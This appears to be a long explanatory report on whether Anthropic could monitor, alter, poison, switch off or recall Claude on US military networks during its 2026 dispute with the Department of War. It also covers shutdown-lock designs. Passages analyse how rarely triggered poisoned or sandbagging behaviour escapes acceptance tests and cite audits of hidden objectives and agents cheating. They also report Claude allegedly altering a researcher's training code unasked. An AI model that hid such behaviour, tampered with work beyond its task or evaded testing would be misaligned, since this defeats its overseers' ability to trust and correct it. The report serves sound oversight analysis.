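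A reader can also mistake legitimate use for misuse. A prompt that mentions tracking millions of Americans might come from a lawyer drafting a memo on why the Department is not allowed to do it.

In the negotiations, Anthropic argued that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If so, an analyst could break the restriction without knowing it, and the wording of the prompt would not show it.

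Use in lethal autonomous warfare is similarly hard to detect. A request to identify the vehicles in an image is the same whether an officer then decides to fire or a weapon fires automatically. That step happens in other software, after Claude has replied.

I think a surveillance program should be easier to catch than a single violation because it would send thousands of prompts, but only if someone examines those prompts together. A reviewer would need to know which office sent them, how many people they covered and where the data came from. The integrator and the Department are much more likely than the developer to have those records, and a risk score for each prompt is a poor substitute for them.

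Even with complete records, the two sides could disagree about whether a use was allowed. The administration official who spoke to Axios said there was a considerable gray area around both of Anthropic's restrictions, and argued that the government therefore shouldn't have to negotiate individual cases with the company. For example, Anthropic might consider a search through records on 500 Americans with suspected links to a foreign government to be mass surveillance, while the Department might consider it ordinary counterintelligence. A monitor could flag such a case, but people would still have to decide what the contract meant before considering a remedy.

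## Can the developer change the model after delivery?

Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that is already running on a classified network, but it trains every version that might replace that copy. The government first warned that Anthropic would alter Claude during an operation. By the summer of 2026, the government's lawyers had largely dropped that claim and were arguing about the next version instead.

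### Why a deployed model stays the same

During training, a program compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. When someone uses the finished model, the computer reads the weights to calculate a reply but doesn't change them, so they stay the same however many prompts the model processes.

Claude takes account of what a user typed earlier in a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one, which doesn't change the model's weights. Emil Michael seems to have pictured this differently, as Defense One (2026) reported his worry that Claude might learn what operators were trying to do in the middle of a mission. Anthropic could train a later model on a mission's records only if someone brought them out of the network and gave them to the company.

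To fix a model, the developer has to train it further. It can't just change a few lines, as programmers often can with ordinary software, because each fact or habit is usually spread over many weights. Each weight also contributes to many unrelated answers, so further training can alter behavior that nobody meant to change. The Department therefore treats each new Claude model as a complete replacement and tests all of it again.

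### What can change while the weights stay the same

A static model can still behave differently from one day to the next, because the weights are only one part of the system. The other parts can change separately:

- **The system prompt** is a set of written instructions that the software puts in front of each user's request. A new line telling the model to answer only from supplied documents takes effect with the next prompt.
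- **Filters**, such as runtime classifiers, have adjustable thresholds. An administrator can make a filter stricter by changing one number.
- **Connected tools and documents** determine what the model can look up and do. The same weights can give a different answer if someone updates the database behind them.

A restriction in one of these outer parts is much easier to remove than one in the weights. Anthropic's commercial models may be an example, although the account comes from a hostile article. Huxiu's *Anthropic旗下Claude被指静默干预研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged limiting Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research in a way users could not see, and withdrew the restriction on June 11. According to the article, that restriction was in the service around the model, but for Fable 5.2 Anthropic limited some of the same abilities during training, which would take a new model to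 undo.

On a classified network, whoever runs the platform controls the settings outside the model itself, including the system prompt. Anthropic can recommend settings when it delivers a model, but Palantir or the Department could presumably change them afterward. If Claude starts refusing a task, an officer should therefore check the platform's settings before suspecting Anthropic.

### How a new version replaces the old one

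The steps below follow the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted. The court did not describe the installation in detail. The hosting arrangement determines which company carries it out.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains a complete new model, including its refusals | Anthropic |
| Delivery | Anthropic provides the model to the Department or a prime contractor | Anthropic, though the recipient can decline |
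| Security tests | The cloud provider and the Department look for weaknesses | Cloud provider and Department |
| Behavioral evaluation | They try the model on prompts that resemble real work | Cloud provider and Department |
| Approval | The Department clears the model for operational use | Department |
| Installation | The platform's operator puts the new model in place of the old one | Department, with the operator |

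Anthropic decides what the model is like and whether to offer it. After that, Anthropic can answer questions and respond to complaints, but it cannot move the model to the next step. If the Department wants the weights changed, it will normally have to ask Anthropic, and the new version goes through the tests again.

The Department can also refuse an update and keep its current version. If the operator saves the old weights, it can go back to them when a new version works poorly. A bad update is therefore less dangerous than on a service the developer runs, where the developer can retire the old version for everyone.

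The Department might instead want to change the weights itself. Besides a copy of the weights, it would need suitable training software, people who know how to use it and a legal right to modify the model. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, argues that the Department needs contractors to grant it rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractors' participation. A developer that refuses to grant these rights keeps some control over future versions even after losing all access to the current one.

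### What the developer can still influence

Anthropic still has considerable influence before delivery, because training determines which requests Claude refuses, how readily it expresses doubt and how well it reads a given language. The Department can test for these traits, but it cannot easily add an ability that Anthropic left out.

One exception is when the customer invites the developer in. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) reports that they were at least customizing models for particular applications. "Customizing" might mean further training, or only writing system prompts and connecting tools.

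In his declaration for the D.C. Circuit, Michael apparently raised this kind of access by Anthropic's cleared engineers. Anthropic answered that only the Department could give an engineer access to a deployed model, and that the engineer would work under its instructions and oversight. This answers the charge of secret access well, but it is less reassuring about a dishonest engineer, since a supervisor may not understand every change a specialist makes.

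### Supplying or withholding the next version

Anthropic can also exert influence by choosing whether to supply the next model. Withholding it would not affect the copy already in use, which would keep working as well as it does today. The military would fall behind gradually, as newer models become available to everyone else.

The Department's own policy makes a supplier's refusal more damaging. Hegseth's January AI strategy calls for a delivery schedule that lets the Department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The Department could ignore a refusal for a long time if it were content with a two-year-old model, but to get every new release within a month it needs the supplier's cooperation several times a year. The deadline also leaves less time for testing, unless developers hand over models before the public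 release.

Anthropic's refusal matters much less if the Department can get a comparable model from OpenAI or Google. People who spoke to Defense One in February 2026 said replacing Claude could take twelve months or longer, while a Department official expected more frontier models to be widely available on GenAI.mil before summer. Both could be right, since putting another model on a platform takes less work than rebuilding everything staff had connected to the old one.

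There is no sign that Anthropic used a future model as a threat. It might have been punished severely if it had, since President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Whether the government could lawfully have forced Anthropic to train and deliver a new model is a much harder question than whether it could keep using the old one.

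The government remained interested in Anthropic's next model after the designation. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The court found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government's interest also shows that a developer can be in a strong position when officials want its new model, even if it has no access to the models they already have.

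### From a mid-operation change to a poisoned update

In his memorandum, Michael warned mainly about interference during a war, but he also mentioned that an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" in a new model might add vulnerabilities that are hard to detect. On March 17 he still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates.

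The government then based its case on model updates. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the government's appeal brief in May relied on the opacity of AI models, the fast pace of their development and refinement, and the breakdown of trust. In the California case, the government called the threat "model poisoning", meaning Anthropic might deliberately train harmful behavior into a future version. It told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

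James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, gave the fullest version of this argument at a hearing on July 30. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Harlow argued that the Department of War needs the latest models and that every update gives the supplier a new chance to slip in a restriction. He said the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but cannot do the same with a model. Anthropic, he argued, might adopt a new policy position and train it into Claude without telling anyone.

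This argument covers two different dangers. A supplier could sabotage a model by poisoning it, which it would want to hide. It could also add an undisclosed guardrail that makes the model refuse tasks the supplier believes it should refuse, which could do harm without any hostile intent. Harlow cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of what the Department fears. That example supports the worry about guardrails but is poor evidence of sabotage, because the refusals were obvious and the agency was not using Claude Gov. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit also mentioned restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

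Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This is wrong for a deployed model, because Anthropic cannot introduce data and the weights don't change. The warning could describe a new version, since new versions sometimes perform worse than old ones at some task, but the Department would be free to reject that version.

Engineers also use "drift" to mean that a static model becomes less accurate as the world changes. A Claude model trained before an enemy fielded a new type of drone may misidentify it, and its error rate on drones will rise as the new type spreads. Supplying current documents helps, but eventually the military will want a newer model. Keeping a model static therefore prevents tampering but also makes the customer depend on the developer again later.

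### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told the court that the government began making its argument about updates only after Anthropic showed that it could not control deployed models. He called the change strong evidence of pretext, and in August the court also counted the shifting explanations against the government. The argument could still be right despite coming late, so Anthropic also had to answer it on its merits.

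Anthropic wrote that the government can directly test any aspect of a model's behavior before deploying it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had planted. The Department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. It also did not dispute that it controls when a future model goes into use.

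Anthropic's other main argument was that every developer poses the same risk. OpenAI's and Google's models are opaque too, and either company could train something harmful into an update. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin asked Harlow whether drones were really so different, since each shipment could contain new software that makes them self-destruct. He replied that AI models are so large and opaque that the Department cannot inspect them as it inspects hardware. His distinction is fair, but it applies to all AI suppliers.

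The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. The risk from an update is roughly the chance that the supplier plants something multiplied by the chance that the tests miss it. The chance that tests miss it is about the same for all comparable models. The government argued that Anthropic was more likely to plant something because it had refused the contract terms, questioned a military operation and criticized the Department in public. Mongan answered that a real saboteur would have promised anything to stay in the supply chain. His argument was stronger, because a company that openly insists on two restrictions gives its customer a reason to look closely at the next model. Changing the contract would not have helped either, because signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not stop Anthropic from poisoning a model if it were willing to do so.

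### How much can acceptance tests catch?

Anthropic's reply about testing is weaker for rare behavior. In a hypothetical example, a new model gives a harmful answer once in every 100,000 prompts, at random, and the Department runs 10,000 independent tests. Each test has a 0.99999 chance of looking normal, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The tests therefore have only about a 9.5% chance of showing the behavior even once.

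The table gives the chance of seeing a behavior at least once for other rates and numbers of tests.

| How often the behavior occurs | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of catching the behavior in the example, the Department would need about 300,000 tests, or 10,000 a day under a 30-day deadline. A computer can easily send that many prompts, but judging the replies by hand would again take more than 40 people. Another program could do most of the grading, though it would make mistakes.

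If military staff then sent the model a million prompts a day, the harmful answer would appear about ten times daily, probably starting on the first day, whether or not any of them recognized it. This is a good reason to introduce a new version gradually and keep the old one ready.

The calculation assumes that the behavior is random, but deliberate behavior might not be. If it depended on a particular circumstance, the number of tests would matter less than whether any included that circumstance. The Department has an advantage here because it knows its missions and can write tests that resemble them.

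A hidden guardrail is usually easier to find than sabotage, in which a model does the work slightly badly without refusing it. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse a whole category of military work, Claude would refuse most such requests, and a tester who tried that category a few dozen times would notice. A competent evaluation would therefore probably find any guardrail broad enough to disrupt operations.

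It can be difficult to tell whether a model's bad answer is the result of deliberate interference or an ordinary error. Huxiu describes a Chinese researcher who found that Claude had changed his training code without asking, cutting the learning rate, which controls how fast a model learns, by a factor of 100. Some users suspect deliberate interference, but it could also be a coding error. An officer who receives a poor analysis from Claude would face the same uncertainty, with less time to investigate.

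In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams look for it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and they found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The Department's evaluation, as the court described it, mostly resembles the fourth team's work.

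Even with access to the weights, a developer may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked investigators to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from models that were simply weaker, and the investigators could not do so reliably. Further training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the weaker models too, which led to false alarms.

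More common misbehavior is much easier to catch. Huxiu cites a 2026 check that found cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs by AI research agents. If a new model misbehaved that often, 200 independent runs would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one case, though reviewers would still have to recognize it.

The district court's finding about testing should therefore not be read to mean that the tests would catch a poisoned model. The government had the burden of showing why the tests were inadequate, and it offered no evidence. It could reasonably have argued on technical grounds that 10,000 clean tests prove little about rare behavior, but the same argument would apply to every other supplier's next model. Better access would help customers check any of these models. The cloud provider or the Department may already hold the weights, but only the developer has the full training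 data and records, so a customer that wants to search properly for hidden behavior should ask for the data and records before it accepts the model.

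## Can the developer switch the model off or take it back?

Anthropic cannot switch off or take back a copy of Claude on a military network. The official who accused it of being able to switch Claude off dropped the claim about three weeks later. When the Department of War decided to get rid of Claude, the department's staff and contractors had to find and replace it, which took about seven months.

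### The kill-switch claim

The main danger Emil Michael described in his memorandum of March 2, 2026 was that Anthropic would make its software stop working, or do something else disastrous, if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic could not have done this, because it didn't know what military staff were using Claude for and had no connection to the machine running it.

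He repeated the warning in his March 17 declaration opposing Anthropic's request for an injunction. That week, the government's lawyers argued that the Department did not have to tolerate a threat to critical systems at "pivotal moments for national defense", according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*.

In a sworn statement on March 20, Thiyagu Ramasamy denied that there was any back door or kill switch. "The technology simply does not function that way", he wrote. Before joining Anthropic in 2025, Ramasamy spent six years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where he oversaw AI deployments for government customers, including classified ones, according to AIChief (2026). Anthropic also said the Department had never raised the fear of a shutdown during their negotiations.

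Michael's March 24 declaration has a section on Anthropic's access to Claude on the Department's systems, the obvious place to answer Ramasamy, but he wrote there only about future updates. He did not retract his earlier claim. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the government's silence on mid-operation interference as a concession that the fear of it was "entirely unfounded".

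### What the finding covers

The court based its finding on a lack of contrary evidence and cited no inspection by a neutral engineer. It decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. Its account of the technology came mainly from declarations by Ramasamy and Anthropic's chief science officer.

This is still strong evidence, because the government was better placed than anyone to prove Anthropic wrong. It controls the networks, had audited its Anthropic software for intrusions, and badly needed a technical reason for the designation. If it had found a hidden connection, it would very probably have told the judge.

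The finding covers Claude on the Department's systems, where a cloud provider or a contractor runs the model. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same about these deployments in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The finding does not cover the commercial service that Anthropic runs itself, or other developers' models, which may reach the military under different arrangements.

The finding concerns Anthropic's own access. AWS or Palantir could stop a model that it runs, and an official might wonder whether either would do so as a favor to Anthropic. AWS owns at least 10% of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's brief, but that stake gives Anthropic no power over AWS, and AWS would risk its own government business by helping. Palantir seems even less likely to help. According to Parloff, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow told the California court in July that the prime contractor,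 apparently Palantir, had grown concerned when Anthropic merely asked about an operation.

A developer could switch the model off without remote access if it had built a lock into the product before delivery. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had done this.

### How the Department removed Claude

The March 5 removal order set a deadline of September 1, 180 days later. It also applied to defense contractors, who had to accept the ban in their current and future contracts with the Department.

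On March 26 the California court blocked the designation but left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The Department kept working on the removal.

The people removing Claude first had to find out where it was being used. This is difficult because a contractor may have built the model into a product that the Department bought under another name. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to inventory Anthropic's products and remove them all by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites a memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

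The Department also needed replacements that could pass its security reviews. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Scientific American reports that swapping in an approved replacement takes minutes. Disconnecting Claude from the software around it takes much longer, because staff have to handle each connection separately. An instruction that produced a reliable summary from Claude may work badly with another model, so people who built elaborate routines around Claude have to retest them.

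Staff then have to learn the new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for the errors Claude used to make and miss those its replacement makes. She studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition.

By July the government was giving September 30 as the completion date. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this included everything on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which staff use to sort and analyze intelligence. Michael said that work had moved "months ago".

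On October 5, 214 days after the removal order, the BBC reported that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The story also appeared in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Department missed its original target because Claude was in several systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The removal still took well under the twelve months or more that some people had predicted in February.

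The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the removal work was over by then, so the ruling can have had little effect on it.

Michael said the change had "been great". He said military users on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had pushed for the change and is not a neutral judge of it, but his account suggests that losing Claude did not seriously impair the system.

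The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos makes it harder to tell whether every part of the Department has stopped. At the July hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. According to Parloff, Harlow objected that the answer was confidential.

The Claude withdrawal was also an easy case, because the customer wanted the model removed and the developer was willing to help. There is no known case of a developer trying to recall a model from a classified network whose owner wants to keep it.

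### Can the developer check that its model is gone?

A customer can stop using a model without deleting it. An administrator can take Claude off a menu in a few minutes and leave the weights on a disk. Deleting Claude would require erasing the weights, including those of older versions, from the servers that ran it, any backups, the systems where the cloud provider and the Department tested it, and any drives used to carry it across the air gap.

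Only the people who control the classified machines can switch the model off or remove it. For Claude, that means the Department, its cloud provider and perhaps Palantir. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at the July hearing that the company had only limited, second-hand information about how far agencies were winding down their use, according to Parloff.

Anthropic could ask for a signed statement that the copies are gone. This would have some value, because an official who signs a false statement takes a personal risk. But the statement could still be false, because an administrator may not know about a backup that a colleague made a year earlier, or may secretly copy the weights before erasing them. Copying a large model is easy, since one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

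Better technology would solve only part of this problem. Some chips can sign a proof of what software they are running, which is called remote attestation. A developer could use this to confirm that a particular server no longer runs Claude, but not to detect a copy on a drive in a safe. To look for copies, an inspector would have to search every storage device the customer owns, including the classified ones, and could still miss one.

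Anthropic could not collect the drives instead, because the government would normally treat them as Secret and keep or destroy them.

A customer might have legitimate reasons to keep a copy. Someone investigating a strike might want to give the same prompts to the same version of Claude to see whether it repeats a mistake. Government lawyers might also want to preserve a model as evidence during a lawsuit about it.

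The Department seems unlikely to be using Claude secretly, at least on the systems it says it has cleared. It has replacements, and officials who called Claude a national security risk would be embarrassed if anyone found them still using it. Secret use is a greater risk when a developer withdraws a model because it objects to how the customer uses it, since the customer then has both a working copy and a motive to keep it. Even if the contract lets the developer end the supply and demand deletion, the developer may never learn that the customer ignored the demand.

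### When the supplier runs the service

Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the military did. On February 27, the day of President Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. By the end of the following week, the Treasury's systems no longer offered the models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

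An agency can end its use of a model by blocking the connection at its firewall only if the model runs outside the agency's network. The agency then has no copies of the weights to find and delete, and the supplier can cut the connection just as easily as the agency can.

#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft did this to a military customer in September 2025. The month before, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that carries out electronic surveillance, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate.

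Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on September 25 that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence concerned the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved, which ended the unit's access to certain storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and its other business with the Israeli military.

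Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content during the review. The investigators used the company's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. A cloud provider can therefore find signs of misuse without reading a customer's files, because it knows which services and how much storage the customer uses. Anthropic has no comparable records of military use on classified networks.

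But Microsoft already had the records and acted only after journalists told it what to look for. In May 2025, it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which is close to one of the two restrictions over which Anthropic lost its military business. Microsoft could enforce its restriction because the unit's files and software were on Microsoft's machines, but it acted too late to stop the unit from keeping the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data center within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

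#### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has carried much of the Ukrainian military's communications since 2022. Ukrainian units have the terminals, but the terminals don't work without a satellite signal, and SpaceX decides where to provide one.

In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. People often describe this as a shutdown because Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying the coverage was already off.

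Reuters also reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops suddenly lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but neither side disputes that SpaceX has the technical ability to cut coverage.

SpaceX can also cut off terminals more selectively. In February 2026 it began working with Ukraine's defense ministry to let only registered terminals connect in Ukraine. This cut off many terminals that Russian troops were using, even though the equipment itself still worked.

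The American military has dealt with this dependence by buying more control. According to Isaacson, SpaceX sold or licensed control over some of the satellites and services in Starshield, its military version of Starlink, to US agencies so that the government could decide how to use them.

#### The F-35

In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, many Europeans asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said the jet had no kill switch, and nobody has publicly proved otherwise.

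The United States could still make the jets much less useful. According to a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the countries that fly the F-35 share a worldwide pool of spare parts that the Pentagon owns. Most of them also rely on the United States for software and for mission data files, which help the aircraft recognize enemy radars and other threats. If the United States stopped supplying the parts, software and data, the jets could still take off the next morning, but over the following months more of them would be waiting for parts, and the rest would have trouble recognizing new threats.

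In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defense minister, suggested that a country could "jailbreak" the F-35's software like an iPhone's. That may be possible, but the country would still need spare parts for the aircraft.

The United States has cut off one F-35 customer completely. It expelled Turkey from the program in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defense system. It did not need a kill switch to keep Turkey's jets because they were still in the United States.

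A copy of Claude on a classified network is more like an F-35 than a Starlink terminal, because it keeps working after the supplier stops helping. But Anthropic would have even less power than the United States has over its F-35 customers, because weights, unlike aircraft, do not wear out. If a server fails, the cloud provider can load the same weights onto another one, so Anthropic's remaining leverage is over the next model.

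The damage from a cut-off also depends on how quickly the customer can find a substitute. Unit 8200 apparently found other storage within days. The Department needed seven months to replace Claude, partly because it had depended on a single model. Michael now calls that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Ukraine had no other satellite network that could carry as much traffic as Starlink, and an air force would need years to replace its F-35s. The Department now wants several developers' models on its networks so that it can switch if one supplier stops cooperating.

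## Could a shutdown lock work without a network connection?

A developer could build a shutdown lock that works across an air gap. Because no stop command can reach the model, it would need regular permission to keep running and would stop when the permission ran out. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes one for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip with no internet connection.

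The connected version of Google's Gemini has a deadman's switch that relies on a network. It shuts the model down after 30 minutes without contact with Google. On a classified network, a person would have to carry in each new permit to keep the model running. Nobody has produced evidence of an offline lock like this in Claude, and there is no public record of one on any other model in classified use. Companies can already buy some of the technology, which they use to protect models from theft.

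| Design | What the customer needs from outside | Who holds the key | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring software license | A signed file with a new expiry date | Developer | Common for ordinary software |
| Encrypted weights and an attested chip | A decryption key | Whoever runs the key service | On sale as protection against theft, not as a shutdown lock |
| Usage limit in the chip | A signed allowance for each chip | A regulator, in most versions | Proposal |
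| Split keys | Signatures from several parties | Each party holds one | Proposal |

### An expiring software license

Software companies often enforce a subscription with a license file, and a developer could do the same with a model. The developer adds a digital signature to the file using a private key that it never shares. The customer's machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

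1. The developer writes a short file that names the model, the customer's machine and an expiry date, and signs it.
2. An operator carries the file across the air gap, as with a software update.
3. The program that runs the model checks the signature and compares the expiry date with the machine's clock.
4. When the date passes, the program stops answering prompts until the operator installs a new file.

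Nothing has to leave the classified network, which avoids the slow review of outgoing files. The permit could enter through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends diodes for buildings that protect models from foreign governments.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes governing AI agents with licenses that each cover one named model and set a time window and a usage budget. The issuer signs the license online, and a local program then counts usage offline. If the connection breaks, users can keep making requests until the license runs out.

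An offline machine has only its own clock, and a faulty clock could end a permit early. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Keyfort, a research system that keeps time inside the protected part of a processor.

A bigger weakness is that the customer's administrators control the program that checks the license, and the weights are stored on the disk in usable form. The lock therefore works only if the customer doesn't tamper with it. It would still be useful with an honest customer, because nobody could run the model past the license's expiry date by accident. An official would have to decide to remove the lock and would be accountable for that decision.

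### Encrypted weights and an attested chip

A developer can encrypt the model's weights on disk, which makes that copy useless without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator can normally read a machine's memory. Confidential computing protects the memory too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that manufacturers fuse keys into chips with this feature. The chip uses these keys to encrypt data before it leaves the processor, so other software on the machine cannot read it.

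The developer also needs to know that its decryption key is going to a genuine chip with the right software. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result so that anyone can trace it to the manufacturer. The measurement is a kind of fingerprint that changes if the software does.

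The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a standard design that combines encryption and attestation for models on a customer's premises:

1. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form.
2. The customer's machine produces signed reports on its hardware and software.
3. A key-release service checks the reports.
4. If the reports pass, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
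5. The model answers prompts there, and the developer does not see the inputs or outputs.

NVIDIA holds the keys used to authenticate the reports, and the developer holds the key to the weights. Whoever runs the key-release service decides when to release the developer's key. Who can see the weights also depends on whose administrators are trusted. In one design in NVIDIA's documentation, the company renting the machines is trusted but their owner is not. If the Department of War rented machines on those terms, the weights would be hidden from the cloud provider but not from the Department.

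This is a real product, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names the computer maker Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI as users who protect model weights with it. Confidential computing now works across several AI chips at once, at least on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The benchmarking paper, from August, describes systems that also encrypt the links between chips. In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this was not yet possible, which would have ruled out using confidential computing for most large models.

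On its own, this design protects the model from theft but does not let the developer stop a running model, because the developer cannot take back the key once the machine has it. A shutdown lock would also need an expiry check in the approved software, so that the program erased its key after, for example, 90 days and had to request a new one. Attestation makes this check much harder to remove than an ordinary license check, because altered software has the wrong fingerprint and gets no key.

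On a classified network, the exchange would be slow if the developer ran the key-release service outside it. An operator would copy the machine's report to a disk, and security staff would review the disk for release. The developer would then check the report and prepare a key that only that machine could use, and the operator would carry the key back. Having the Department run the service inside the network would be far easier. The weights would still be protected against theft, but the Department would decide who got the key, so the developer would have no shutdown lock.

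Attestation can also lock out an honest customer. If the Department installs an urgent security fix, the fingerprint may change, and the model then won't start again until the developer approves the new version. A replacement for a broken server would need approval too.

### Usage limits built into the chip

A lock built into the chip would not depend on the software around the model. Researchers have proposed such locks mainly to enforce export controls, by making smuggled chips useless. The chips would need permits, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares to "temporary passwords" that unlock a set amount of computing. When that amount ran out, the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator got another permit.

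Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's built-in software:

1. The owner sends a regulator the identification numbers of its chips. For air-gapped chips, Petrie suggests an email or a web form.
2. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, with the chip's number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work.
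3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, and records the license number so that nobody can use the file twice.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

A license that expires after a set amount of work does not need a reliable clock. *Resourced Authority* lists tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) among the things a license could count. But a license measured in tokens would run out fastest when military staff used the model most, which could well be during a crisis.

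Power cuts are also a problem because, in the 2024 design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license. The owner can keep spare licenses in the chip's memory and restart it without help. Petrie treats a large stockpile as a weakness because an owner could keep going after the regulator had stopped issuing licenses, but a military would see it as a useful reserve.

Petrie's 2025 design is stricter. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs to work. Every block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It then generates a random number, and only a permit signed for that number will add to the allowance, so a permit prepared in advance cannot restart the chip. After a power failure at a remote base, the model would stay off until the base had sent a request and received a permit.

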